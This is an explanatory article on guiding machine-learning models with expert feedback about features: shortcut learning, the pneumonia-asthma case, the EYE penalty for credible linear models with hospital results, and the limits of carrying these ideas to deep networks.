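# Guiding neural networks with expert feedback on features and concepts

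## Why accurate models may need an expert's guidance

A machine-learning model learns from past examples to predict an outcome, and developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on examples the models have not seen. Expert feedback adds a second criterion, which is whether the model bases its predictions on the right evidence. An expert, such as a doctor or a biologist, identifies the evidence that should count, and training penalises the model for relying on anything else. This matters most when the training data come from one setting and the model is used in another, because the model can pass every available test and still fail in use.

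Later papers keep returning to one example, a large American project of the mid-1990s on pneumonia. Writing in 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe its aim: to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate candidates were neural networks, models that pass their input through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear steps. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler linear method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor; guessing scores 0.5.)

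The team was also testing a rule-based learner, which was less accurate but readable, and it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to a first-person account of the project, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought it over and answered that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that scored them as low risk would have sent home the very people whom intensive care had been saving. (Some retellings, including that of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the predicted outcome as readmission to hospital. It was death.)

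The logistic regression model had learned that asthma lowers risk, which showed up as a negative weight on asthma. The team could easily fix this by setting the weight to zero or making it positive. Nobody saw the same rule inside the neural networks, but the team inferred that they must have learned it too. The networks could also be repaired, for instance by retraining them without the asthma column, but the team worried about what else they might have learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one could have checked. The team therefore used logistic regression.

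The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. The model is a sum of one curve per feature plus a few terms for pairs of features, where a feature is one coordinate of a model's input, such as a lab value, a word count or a pixel. It again gave lower risk to patients with asthma. It also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original study had missed and that may have the same cause.

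### Shortcuts and underspecified problems

Asthma acted here as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it in use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for the decision rule built on such a cue, and give a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned position rather than shape. Either rule would have worked on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

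Much larger models have the same problem. *MIRAGE* (March 2026) tested frontier models, the most capable of their time, on image benchmarks with the images removed. For every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained only on questions and answers, beat both the frontier models and human radiologists on a chest radiology benchmark. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists cues that make such scores possible in medical multiple-choice questions: an unusually specific answer option, a hint in the wording, visible text in the image, and an annotation that points to the answer.

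How much accuracy a model loses when a shortcut is removed depends on where the shortcut came from. The asthma pattern was real in the pneumonia data, so an expert who overrules the asthma weight has to accept slightly less accurate predictions of the recorded deaths in the historical test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of problem a structural failure and cites the pneumonia study as an example.

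The stars and moons, by contrast, are an underspecified problem: several models fit the training data equally well but rely on different evidence. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such problems in working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained each system several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests on behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not cover. In every application, copies with the same held-out accuracy behaved differently under stress, whereas a structural fault should have affected all copies alike. If an equally accurate model that relies on the right evidence exists, guidance can in principle steer training towards it without reducing accuracy.

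### Two identical columns

The smallest underspecified problem has two features. Let the outcome be $y = x_1$, where $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A second column, $x_2$, records something that merely accompanied the cause, and in the training data the two columns are identical, row by row. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which on these data equals $(w_1 + w_2)x_1$. Its mean squared error is therefore

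$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2,$$

and every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly.

Practitioners usually add a penalty on the size of the weights to keep a model from fitting noise. The L2 penalty is $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ and the L1 penalty, or lasso, is $\lambda(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the weights still sum to practically 1. With $w_2 = 1 - w_1$, the L2 penalty is proportional to $w_1^2 + (1 - w_1)^2$, which is smallest at $w_1 = 0.5$, so L2 gives an even split. The L1 penalty is the same for every split without a negative weight, so it leaves the choice among them open. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the sum below 1 but changes neither result. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves more generally that, with identical columns, any strictly convex penalty (L2 is one) gives equal weights,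 while L1 has many equally good solutions.

Suppose the model is then used where $x_2$ has become noise, independent of $x_1$ but with the same mean and variance. When the weights sum to 1, each prediction is off by $w_2(x_2 - x_1)$, and the mean squared error is $2w_2^2$. A model that always predicted 0 would have a mean squared error of 1.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Training error | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Error once $x_2$ is noise |
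|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The L2 penalty therefore reliably produces a mediocre model. The L1 penalty can produce anything from a perfect model to one twice as bad as a constant guess, depending on details of the software.

Exact duplicates are rare in real data, and *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that the L1 solution is unique with probability one when the data come from a continuous distribution. But Zou and Hastie point out that among highly correlated columns, L1 tends to keep just one, regardless of which is the right one. The choice can even depend on the units. In lecture slides on regularisation, Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) note that when one column is a multiple of another, L1 puts all the weight on the column with the larger scale. If $x_2$ is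 recorded in units that double its values, L1 gives weights of 0 and 0.5, so the whole prediction rests on the wrong column. L2 gives weights of 0.2 and 0.4, so $x_2$ supplies four-fifths of every prediction. Putting the columns on a common scale first removes this effect, but it also makes them identical, so the tie returns.

A person who knows that $x_1$ is the cause can break the tie. The EYE penalty ("expert yielded estimates") is one way to add that knowledge to the training loss.

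### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more data may not replace an expert's guidance. In the two-column problem, a million more rows would change nothing if $x_1 = x_2$ in all of them. Wang (2022), in *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning*, makes the same point with photographs. If the task is to tell dogs from wolves and every dog in the collection is indoors, more photographs from that collection may leave "indoors" as good a cue as "dog". *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) formalizes the point for data from several environments (hospitals, say) that differ only in how the misleading features shift with the label. If that shift is the same in every environment, no sample size is large enough to identify the part of the input whose relation to the label is stable.

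Data from a different source can rule out one shortcut but introduce another. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second dataset and tested on both. They scored each network on its worst group, where a group is the sick or the healthy patients of one hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), the added data lowered that score, even though they came from one of the hospitals used for testing. The likely reason is that hospitals differ in how common a disease is and leave recognisable traces in their images, so a network trained on both can guess the disease from the hospital. The errors fit this explanation in 37 of the 47 cases, where accuracy rose for patients whom such a guess would get right and fell for those whom it would get wrong.

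More training data can still help, though. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match images with text. In its hardest benchmark, models have to identify a car's type when both the background and a nearby object may mislead them. Worst-group accuracy on this benchmark had essentially no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05) but a moderate one with the size of the training set (0.41), perhaps because larger web collections are also more varied. Data selection also mattered. Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size.

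For pneumonia, the informative data would have to come from asthmatic patients who did not get intensive care. Caruana and colleagues observe that changing patients' care to obtain such data is usually unethical. The remaining option is to rely on people who understand how the records came about.

### Attributions, and what an expert can supply

Using that knowledge in training requires a measure of how much a model relies on each piece of evidence. One such measure is an attribution, the amount that a feature contributed to a prediction. In a linear model, the weight $w_j$ can serve as the attribution for the model as a whole, and weight times value, $w_jx_j$, for a single prediction. For a training row with $x_1 = x_2 = 3$, the model with the even split has attributions of 1.5 and 1.5, and the model that uses only the cause has 3 and 0. Both predict 3. The two models have the same accuracy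 on the training data, but their attributions differ, so training can distinguish them with an attribution penalty, a term in the loss that grows when attributions disagree with what the expert said.

A neural network has no single weight per feature, so a common substitute is the input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the output $f$ changes when feature $j$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model this gradient equals the weight $w_j$ on every example, but in a network it varies between examples. Ross and colleagues caution that it can be too small to be informative far from the decision boundary, the border between one answer and another.

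Two other methods compare the input with a reference, such as a black image. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiply it by each feature's change between the two. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change in output when a feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added. In Wang's example, if either of two people could move a table alone, each gets half the credit.

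What experts can say about the evidence depends on the kind of data, and it comes in roughly four forms:

- A list of relevant features. For many diseases the medical literature on risk factors already contains one. A list suits tables, in which a column means the same thing for every patient.
- A mask on one example, which is a form of rationale, an expert's marking of the evidence that should, or should not, decide that example. Ross and colleagues use a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the network ought to ignore the input. They penalise the use of those inputs and do not delete them, since a human mask may be imprecise.
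- A named concept, meaning a property that a person can name. A bird expert, as Wang remarks, can easily say that a species has a red beak and would struggle to mark the exact pixels.
- A verdict on a concept that the model has found. The expert specifies nothing beforehand, and accepts or rejects what training has turned up.

The doctors in the pneumonia project gave something close to a verdict on what the model had learned. A list of relevant features would not have exposed the model's error, because the doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor and would have included it. The model was right to use asthma but wrong to treat it as lowering the risk.

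## Credible linear models and the EYE penalty

In a linear model, the weights also serve as attributions, so an expert's advice about which evidence to use can become a condition on the weights. The advice may apply to single examples, as a mask does, or to features in general, as a list of risk factors does.

### Rationales for movie reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used feedback on individual movie reviews. Each review was labelled positive or negative, and an annotator highlighted the passages that justified the label. Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear model trained to score every positive example at 1 or more and every negative example at −1 or less, while keeping the weights small.

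For each highlighted passage they made a contrast example, a copy of the review without that passage. The classifier then had to be more confident about the original than about the copy:

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu,$$

where $x$ is the review, $v$ the copy, $y$ the label (1 or −1) and $\mu$ the required margin. Training could violate the condition at a cost. The inputs recorded only which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks a review contained, so $x$ and $v$ differ only in the words that vanished with the passage. The condition therefore amounts to a demand on attributions: together, those words must contribute at least $\mu$ towards the correct label. It also needs no new software, since $(x - v)/\mu$ can go into the training set as one more example.

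With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy on held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews were highlighted, accuracy was 91.7%. Most annotators took only about twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it, because they had to find the evidence anyway.

Two further runs tested whether the highlighted passages contained all the useful evidence. An ordinary SVM was less accurate when trained on reviews without those passages, and even less accurate when trained on the passages alone. The annotators had found strong evidence, but the text they left unmarked also contained a good deal of it.

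The annotators also disagreed with each other. In four cases, one highlighted a passage as a reason for a positive verdict and another highlighted part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later treated highlighting as a random process. They assumed that an annotator knows the right weights and chooses passages with probabilities that depend on those weights, so the choices are evidence about the weights.

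### Weighted L1 penalties

Highlighting has to start afresh with every review, whereas an expert has to list the relevant features of a table only once. The simplest way to use a list is to charge different features different prices. The weighted L1 penalty, or weighted lasso, is

$$\lambda\sum_j c_j|w_j|,$$

with a low price $c_j$ for features that the expert considers relevant and a high one for the rest. The prices are fixed in advance. In the related adaptive lasso they come from the data, which is the only difference between the two according to *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2009).

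The penalty weights can come from many sources. *Feature-weighted elastic net* (2020) derives them from outside information about the features. In LLM-Lasso, which Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) examine in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, a language model rates each feature's importance in place of an expert. Each feature's penalty weight is its rating raised to the power $-\eta$. Setting $\eta = 0$ makes all the weights equal, which gives the ordinary lasso, and a larger $\eta$ gives the ratings more influence.

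A weighted L1 penalty can already favor a listed column over an identical unlisted one. If the penalty per unit of weight is 1 for the listed column and 3 for the unlisted one, all the weight goes to the listed column. But if both columns are listed, they have the same penalty rate, so the penalty doesn't determine how the weight is split between them, and the model may drop one of two risk factors that a doctor would expect to see. Someone also has to choose the ratio between the penalty rates, and a high ratio can be harmful when the list is wrong.

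### What makes a linear model credible

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, began by defining what a list should achieve. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of all features and $\mathcal{K}$ the expert-listed features, those the expert has named as relevant to the outcome. A linear model is credible if it meets two constraints:

- Structure: within any group $\mathcal{C}$ of correlated, relevant features, the weights on the listed members ($\mathcal{K}\cap\mathcal{C}$) are dense, meaning that the model uses them all, and the weights on the unlisted members ($\mathcal{C}\setminus\mathcal{K}$) are sparse, meaning mostly zero.
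- Performance: the model predicts about as well as models trained with other penalties.

A group is "relevant" here if it helps predict the outcome. The model can ignore a group that the data don't support, whatever the expert said. If a relevant group has no listed member, the model should use only a few of its features, ideally one.

The definition sets no threshold for "correlated", and "about as well" is specified only in the experiments, where it means no statistically significant difference in AUC from the best linear model. The definition also compares the model with the expert's list, not with the true causes, so a model can be perfectly credible and still wrong if the expert is wrong in a way that the data do not reveal.

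### From the naive penalty to EYE

The structure constraint suggests an obvious penalty. L2 spreads weight evenly over correlated features and L1 produces zeros, so one could apply L2 to the listed features and L1 to the others:

$$q(w) = (1-\beta)\,\lVert w_{\text{listed}}\rVert_2^2 + 2\beta\,\lVert w_{\text{unlisted}}\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of squares, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

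This penalty fails on two identical features, one listed and one not. Suppose the data require the two weights to sum to 3, and let $\beta = 0.5$. If the listed feature has weight $l$, the penalty is $0.5\,l^2 + (3 - l)$, which is smallest at $l = 1$, so the unlisted feature gets the larger weight, 2.

The problem is that a squared penalty gets steeper as the weight grows, while an absolute penalty has a constant slope. Adding weight to the listed feature increases the penalty very little at first, but beyond $l = \beta/(1-\beta)$ it increases the penalty more than adding weight to the unlisted feature would, so the unlisted feature gets the rest. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a required sum of 10, the listed feature would get 1 and the unlisted feature 9. With a required sum of 0.8, the listed feature would get everything. Which feature the model relies on thus depends on the size of the weights,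 which depends on factors such as the units of the outcome and the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues fixed this by keeping one level curve of $q$, the set of all pairs of listed weight $l$ and unlisted weight $u$ with the same penalty, and discarding the others. With identical columns, all pairs with the same sum $l + u$ fit equally well and lie on a line of slope −1. The solution is the point where that line first touches a level curve. The listed feature gets all the weight only if this point is the corner on the listed axis, where $u = 0$.

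On the curve $(1-\beta)l^2 + 2\beta u = c$, the slope is

$$\frac{du}{dl} = -\frac{(1-\beta)\,l}{\beta}.$$

It equals −1 at $l = \beta/(1-\beta)$. That point lies on the listed axis only for the curve with $c = \beta^2/(1-\beta)$, which is $l^2 + 2u = 1$ when $\beta = 0.5$.

The new penalty uses enlarged and reduced copies of this one curve as its level curves. The penalty of a pair $(l, u)$ is the factor $t$ by which the curve has to grow to reach it:

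$$\left(\frac{l}{t}\right)^2 + \frac{2u}{t} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t^2 - 2ut - l^2 = 0 .$$

The positive solution is $t = u + \sqrt{u^2 + l^2}$. With many features, the same steps give the EYE penalty:

$$\text{EYE}(w) = \lVert w_{\text{unlisted}}\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert w_{\text{unlisted}}\rVert_1^2 + \lVert w_{\text{listed}}\rVert_2^2}\,.$$

For weights that must sum to 3, the two penalties compare as follows.

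| Listed weight | Unlisted weight | Naive penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The naive penalty is smallest at 1 and 2, and the EYE penalty at 3 and 0. Doubling the required sum would double every number in the EYE column, so the same row would still have the smallest EYE penalty.

Any slope between −1 and 0 at the corner would have put all the weight on the listed feature. A slope of 0 corresponds to $\beta = 1$, where listed features are not penalized. Wang and colleagues chose −1 because it favors listed features the least while still breaking the tie.

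They compared the two penalties on 100 data points with two identical columns, one of them listed. Wang's dissertation reports the log ratio of the listed feature's weight to the unlisted one's, which is positive when the listed feature has more weight. With the naive penalty at $\beta = 0.6$, the log ratio fell from 1.83 at $\lambda = 0.1$ to −1.55 at $\lambda = 0.005$, so weakening the penalty made the model give more weight to the unlisted feature. At $\beta = 1$ the log ratio stayed positive, but accuracy dropped to 88% at one of the stronger settings, where EYE had 96%. With EYE the log ratio was always positive, though it shrank from 14.54 to 0.11 as the penalty weakened. In theory EYE should make the unlisted weight exactly zero at any strength, so the optimiser had presumably stopped before reaching the minimum.

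### What the penalty guarantees

EYE is a norm, so it is convex, and scaling all weights by a factor scales the penalty by the same factor. When it is added to a convex training loss such as squared error, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Its only parameter is the overall strength $\lambda$, because every choice of $\beta$ produces the same curve at a different size. The naive penalty and the elastic net (a mixture of L1 and L2) each need a second parameter.

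The EYE penalty has two familiar penalties as special cases. If every feature is on the list, it is the L2 norm $\lVert w\rVert_2$, without the square used in the usual L2 penalty. If the list is empty, it is twice the L1 penalty.

If two columns are identical and only one is listed, the unlisted one gets a weight of exactly zero. If both are listed, they get equal weights. If neither is listed, the penalty leaves the split between them undetermined, as L1 does. The first case follows from how fast the penalty grows with each weight. Write $U$ for the sum of the absolute unlisted weights and $Z$ for the square root in the formula. The penalty grows at a rate of $1 + U/Z$ in unlisted weight, which is never below 1, and at a rate of $w_k/Z$ in the weight on listed feature $k$, which is never above 1. So moving weight from an unlisted column to its listed twin never raises the penalty, and lowers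 it as long as any unlisted weight remains. Wang and colleagues prove the result for squared error, but the argument works for any loss that depends only on the predictions.

Real features are rarely identical, and here the guarantees become weaker. For two listed features with correlation $\rho$ and weights of the same sign, on standardised data with $n$ rows,

$$\frac{|w_i - w_j|}{Z} \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\,\lVert y\rVert_2}{n\lambda}.$$

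The more correlated the two features are, the closer their weights must be. The weighted L1 penalty lacks this grouping effect. The general version of the theorem also covers a listed feature paired with an unlisted one, but in that case it doesn't constrain the weights, because the left side becomes $|w_i|/Z$, which never exceeds 1, and the right side is always at least 1. The proof that EYE favours listed features therefore covers only perfect correlation, and evidence for weaker correlations has to come from experiments.

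EYE also does not completely remove a listed feature that has no bearing on the outcome. When all features are uncorrelated, the solution sets small unlisted weights to exactly zero but only shrinks listed ones, so a useless listed feature typically keeps a small weight.

### Two hospital studies

The larger study predicted which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterial infection of the gut. The data covered 143,602 adult hospitalisations between 2010 and 2015, of which 1.09% led to a diagnosed infection. Each day of a stay had 4,739 yes-or-no variables, such as medications, procedures and locations in the hospital. Wang and colleagues worked with infectious-disease experts to identify 264 of these as known risk factors. They trained on the first five years of data and tested on the last year.

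The second study used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, taken from the public PhysioNet Challenge 2012 dataset, to predict deaths in hospital. The data covered 4,000 patients and 130 features, with a quarter of the patients held out for testing. The 16 entries on the list were age and the 15 measurements used in SAPS-I, an established score for the risk of death in intensive care.

To measure agreement with the list, Wang and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute size of their weights and computed average precision (AP). AP is usually computed by finding, at each listed feature, the share of features ranked up to that point that are listed, and then averaging those shares. A model that ranks all listed features first scores 1. "Near zero" in the table below is the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest. OWL is an L1 penalty in which each weight's coefficient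 depends on its rank by size.

| Method | AP, *C. difficile* | AP, PhysioNet | AUC, *C. difficile* | AUC, PhysioNet | Near zero, *C. difficile* | Near zero, PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed features only | 1 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.754 | 0.998 | 0.877 |
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.671 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 0.980 | 0.794 |
| EYE, permuted list | 0.031 | 0.589 | 0.748 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Weighted L1 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.764 | 0.810 | 0.884 | 0.824 |
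| Weighted L2 | 0.031 | 0.209 | 0.768 | 0.810 | 0.755 | 0.069 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.153 | 0.754 | 0.818 | 0.880 | 0.649 |
| L1 | 0.032 | 0.131 | 0.760 | 0.823 | 0.856 | 0.779 |
| OWL | 0.028 | 0.108 | 0.548 | 0.794 | 0.544 | 0.046 |

EYE had by far the highest AP of the methods that could use every feature. Its AUC was only 0.015 below the best on *C. difficile* and 0.008 below on PhysioNet. Its *C. difficile* model was also much easier to read, with about 95 weights that were not near zero, compared with about 680 for L1.

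The model restricted to listed features had an AUC of only 0.598 on *C. difficile*, not far above guessing. As with the movie reviews, the experts' evidence was not enough by itself. On PhysioNet the restriction reduced performance much less, perhaps because the other features mostly repeated information in the listed ones.

Wang later tried a cruder alternative on PhysioNet, deleting every unlisted feature whose correlation with some listed feature exceeded a threshold and then training with an L2 penalty. A threshold of 0.4 gave an AP of 0.541 and an AUC of 0.760, while a threshold of 0.8 gave an AP of 0.260 and an AUC of 0.789. EYE was better on both measures, which makes sense because the filter deletes correlated features even when they add information about the outcome.

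### What average precision measures

The models were trained and scored with the same feature list, so a high AP is evidence that the penalty worked, but not that the list was right. For example, the model that used only the listed features had a perfect AP and the second-worst AUC on *C. difficile*.

Together, though, AP and AUC show that EYE found a model that relied much more on recognised risk factors and predicted almost as well. The data must therefore have allowed models to rely on quite different features with similar performance. That may be reason enough for a doctor to choose the model that relies more on recognised risk factors.

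The *C. difficile* values themselves are puzzling. Under the usual definition, a random ranking of the 4,739 variables would score about 0.06 on average, and a ranking with all 264 listed variables at the very bottom would score just under 0.03. Six of the eight methods scored between 0.028 and 0.033. Either they all ranked the known risk factors close to last, or the AP calculation was unusual; Wang and colleagues do not comment on it. It seems safer to compare EYE's 0.204 with chance than with its rivals, which makes it about three and a half times as good and not "an order of magnitude" better, as they put it. (Even against the rivals the factor is about six.)

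On PhysioNet, a random ranking would score about 0.15, so 0.671 is a clear success by this measure. But many of the features are different summaries of the same measurement. The listed version of a lab value is its most abnormal reading in the first 24 hours, and the unlisted versions are its maximum, mean and minimum over 48 hours. A model that switches from the unlisted versions to the listed one gains AP without using what a doctor would consider different evidence.

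AP also ignores the sign of a weight, as does EYE, so neither would have caught the asthma error in the pneumonia project.

Neither study tested what happens when a shortcut stops working. The *C. difficile* test data came from a later year at the same hospital, and the PhysioNet test patients were a random quarter of the same dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that credible models may be more robust when correlations change.

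### When the list is wrong

Wang and colleagues used the permuted list in the table to test the effect of bad advice. They shuffled the real list at random, so that it named as many features as before but mostly the wrong ones, and trained with EYE again. On *C. difficile*, AUC was only slightly lower (0.748, compared with 0.753 for the real list), and AP was low. They conclude that bad advice does not bias EYE severely.

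On PhysioNet, the shuffled list gave an AP of 0.589. Among the methods that could use every feature, only EYE with the real list scored higher. The paper does not specify whether the 0.589 measures agreement with the real list or the shuffled one. If it was the real list, random advice somehow led the model to the experts' features, although L1 without advice scored only 0.131. The shuffled list is more likely. In that case, the model followed a random list nearly as closely as it had followed the experts, and its AUC fell by 0.023. Wang and colleagues explain that the features are so correlated that the data support either set, which fits this reading. But then high agreement with a list is weak evidence for the list, since a random one can achieve it too.

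They also ran a synthetic test in which the expert could be wrong. The data had about ten groups of about twenty features each, with a correlation of 0.95 within groups, and the expert's list contained a random half of the features. EYE matched the list's pattern within groups better than the other penalties did, with the same AUC. However, the simulation always divided a group's true effect among its listed members, so the expert could be wrong only by listing features from a group that hardly mattered. The test therefore didn't cover the case where the expert lists a proxy and the real cause is an unlisted feature in the same group.

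That second error is easy to calculate by hand in a simple example. The outcome equals an unlisted feature, and the only listed feature is a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Training minimises half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, using standardised features and unlimited data.

| Penalty | Proxy, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Cause, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Proxy, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Cause, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
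|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| EYE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Weighted L1 (prices 1 and 3) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

At the stronger setting, the weighted L1 penalty drops the cause and EYE splits the weight evenly, so EYE's mild preference for the list does limit the harm. The mistake also raises the mean squared error, which is 0.01 for L1, 0.07 for EYE and 0.20 for weighted L1. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on held-out data would therefore choose a weaker penalty, at which all three models rely mainly on the cause.

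Tuning is a less reliable safeguard when data are scarce. Skinner and colleagues simulated datasets with 100 or 250 rows and 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered, and varied the quality of the importance ratings from random to perfect. With mediocre ratings, LLM-Lasso's error in estimating the weights was up to 1.64 times that of the plain lasso, even though cross-validation could have removed the ratings' influence by choosing $\eta = 0$. Their own method turns the ratings into prior probabilities that each feature belongs in the model, and gives $\eta = 0$ a prior probability of one half. With random ratings it did about as well as the same model without ratings, and in one setting good ratings cut the error to a quarter.

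Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Prior Lasso for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, combine several lists of features. They first fit a separate model for each list, treating the list as fully reliable by leaving its features unpenalised. They then pull the final model towards the predictions of these models, most strongly towards those that agree best with the current data. In their example, 20 of 1,000 features mattered, and each of two lists named ten relevant and ten irrelevant features. Even though half of each list was wrong, using the better list alone reduced model error from the plain lasso's 1.695 to 0.919, and using both lists reduced it to 0.871.

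All of these safeguards check the advice against the data, so they can catch an error only if it makes the predictions worse. If the list includes a proxy instead of the cause, and the two have identical values in every training row, none of the safeguards would detect the error.

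## Why the linear method does not carry over to deep networks

The EYE penalty relies on four properties of a linear model trained on tabular data: a feature's weight is also its importance, that importance is the same for every example, the training problem is convex, and an expert can name the relevant columns. None of these holds for a deep network that classifies photographs, though some are easier to restore than others.

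### A weight is no longer an attribution

The smallest deep network has one input $x$, one hidden unit that computes $w_1x$, and the output

$$f = w_2w_1x .$$

The output depends on $x$ only through the product $w_2w_1$. The network therefore computes the same function, with the same predictions and attributions, whether $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$ or $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$. But a penalty on the first-layer weight, $|w_1|$, is ten times smaller for the second pair, so training can lower the penalty without changing how the network uses $x$. Training can keep shrinking $w_1$ and increasing $w_2$ indefinitely, for example to $w_1 = 0.01$ and $w_2 = 100$, so "minimise the training error plus $\lambda|w_1|$" has no solution. The same rescaling works with ReLU units, a common type of hidden unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0.

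Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, use first-layer weights to select relevant features from strongly correlated ones, and they prevent this rescaling with an L2 penalty on the later layers. In the small network, that means adding a multiple of $w_2^2$:

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Slope of the output | First-layer penalty, $\lvert w_1\rvert$ | With the second layer, $\lvert w_1\rvert + w_2^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
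| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 50.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 5,000.01 |

The best pair is now 1 and 1. The first-layer weight is again related to the slope, but not proportional to it. The smallest penalty for a slope of $p$ is $1.5\,|p|^{2/3}$, so a slope eight times as large has a penalty only four times as large. In a linear model, the L1 penalty would be eight times as large.

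Large weights can also make a feature look more important than it is. If two hidden units both receive $x$ with a weight of 1 and the output subtracts one unit from the other, the contributions of $x$ cancel and it has no effect on the output.

A first-layer penalty can still be worth having, because the network can't use a feature if every weight leaving it is exactly zero. *NIMO* (2025), a model that combines readable coefficients with a neural network, includes such a penalty. Removing the penalty in a test on synthetic data made performance worse, and the network began to use two redundant features. However, *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) found that first-layer penalties failed in a small network on a task where they had worked in a linear model.

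### Importance depends on the input

Now let $f = x_1x_2$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, and vice versa, so each feature's importance equals the value of the other. Suppose $x_1$ is the dose of a drug, and $x_2$ is 1 for patients with failing kidneys and 0 for everyone else. The gradient for the dose is then 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. A doctor could rightly list the dose as a relevant feature and still object if the model used it for a patient with healthy kidneys.

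Averaging over patients does not solve this. If $x_2$ takes positive and negative values equally often, the average gradient for $x_1$ can be 0 even though $x_1$ affects nearly every prediction. The average absolute gradient avoids the cancellation, but it doesn't show which patients the feature matters for. Ross and colleagues considered using one mask for a whole dataset but decided against it because, with a nonlinear decision boundary, many features are relevant only in the context of particular examples.

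The definition of credibility has the same problem, since it requires a model to use every listed member of a relevant group. If the gradient of the model's output with respect to the dose is 0 for 95% of patients, it is unclear whether the model uses the dose.

There is a less obvious problem too. In a linear model, the gradient on one example is the gradient everywhere, so attributions on the training data show how the model will behave on any other data. Take the two identical columns again, with $y = x_1 = x_2$ in every training row, and suppose a network has learned

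$$f = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

The second term and its gradient are zero on every training row, so the network fits perfectly and its gradients assign everything to $x_1$. But if $x_2$ later becomes independent noise, and both columns have a normal distribution, the mean squared error is 12. A linear model that put all its weight on the wrong column had an error of only 2. No penalty on the training gradients could distinguish this network from one that uses only $x_1$.

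### Training can end in different places

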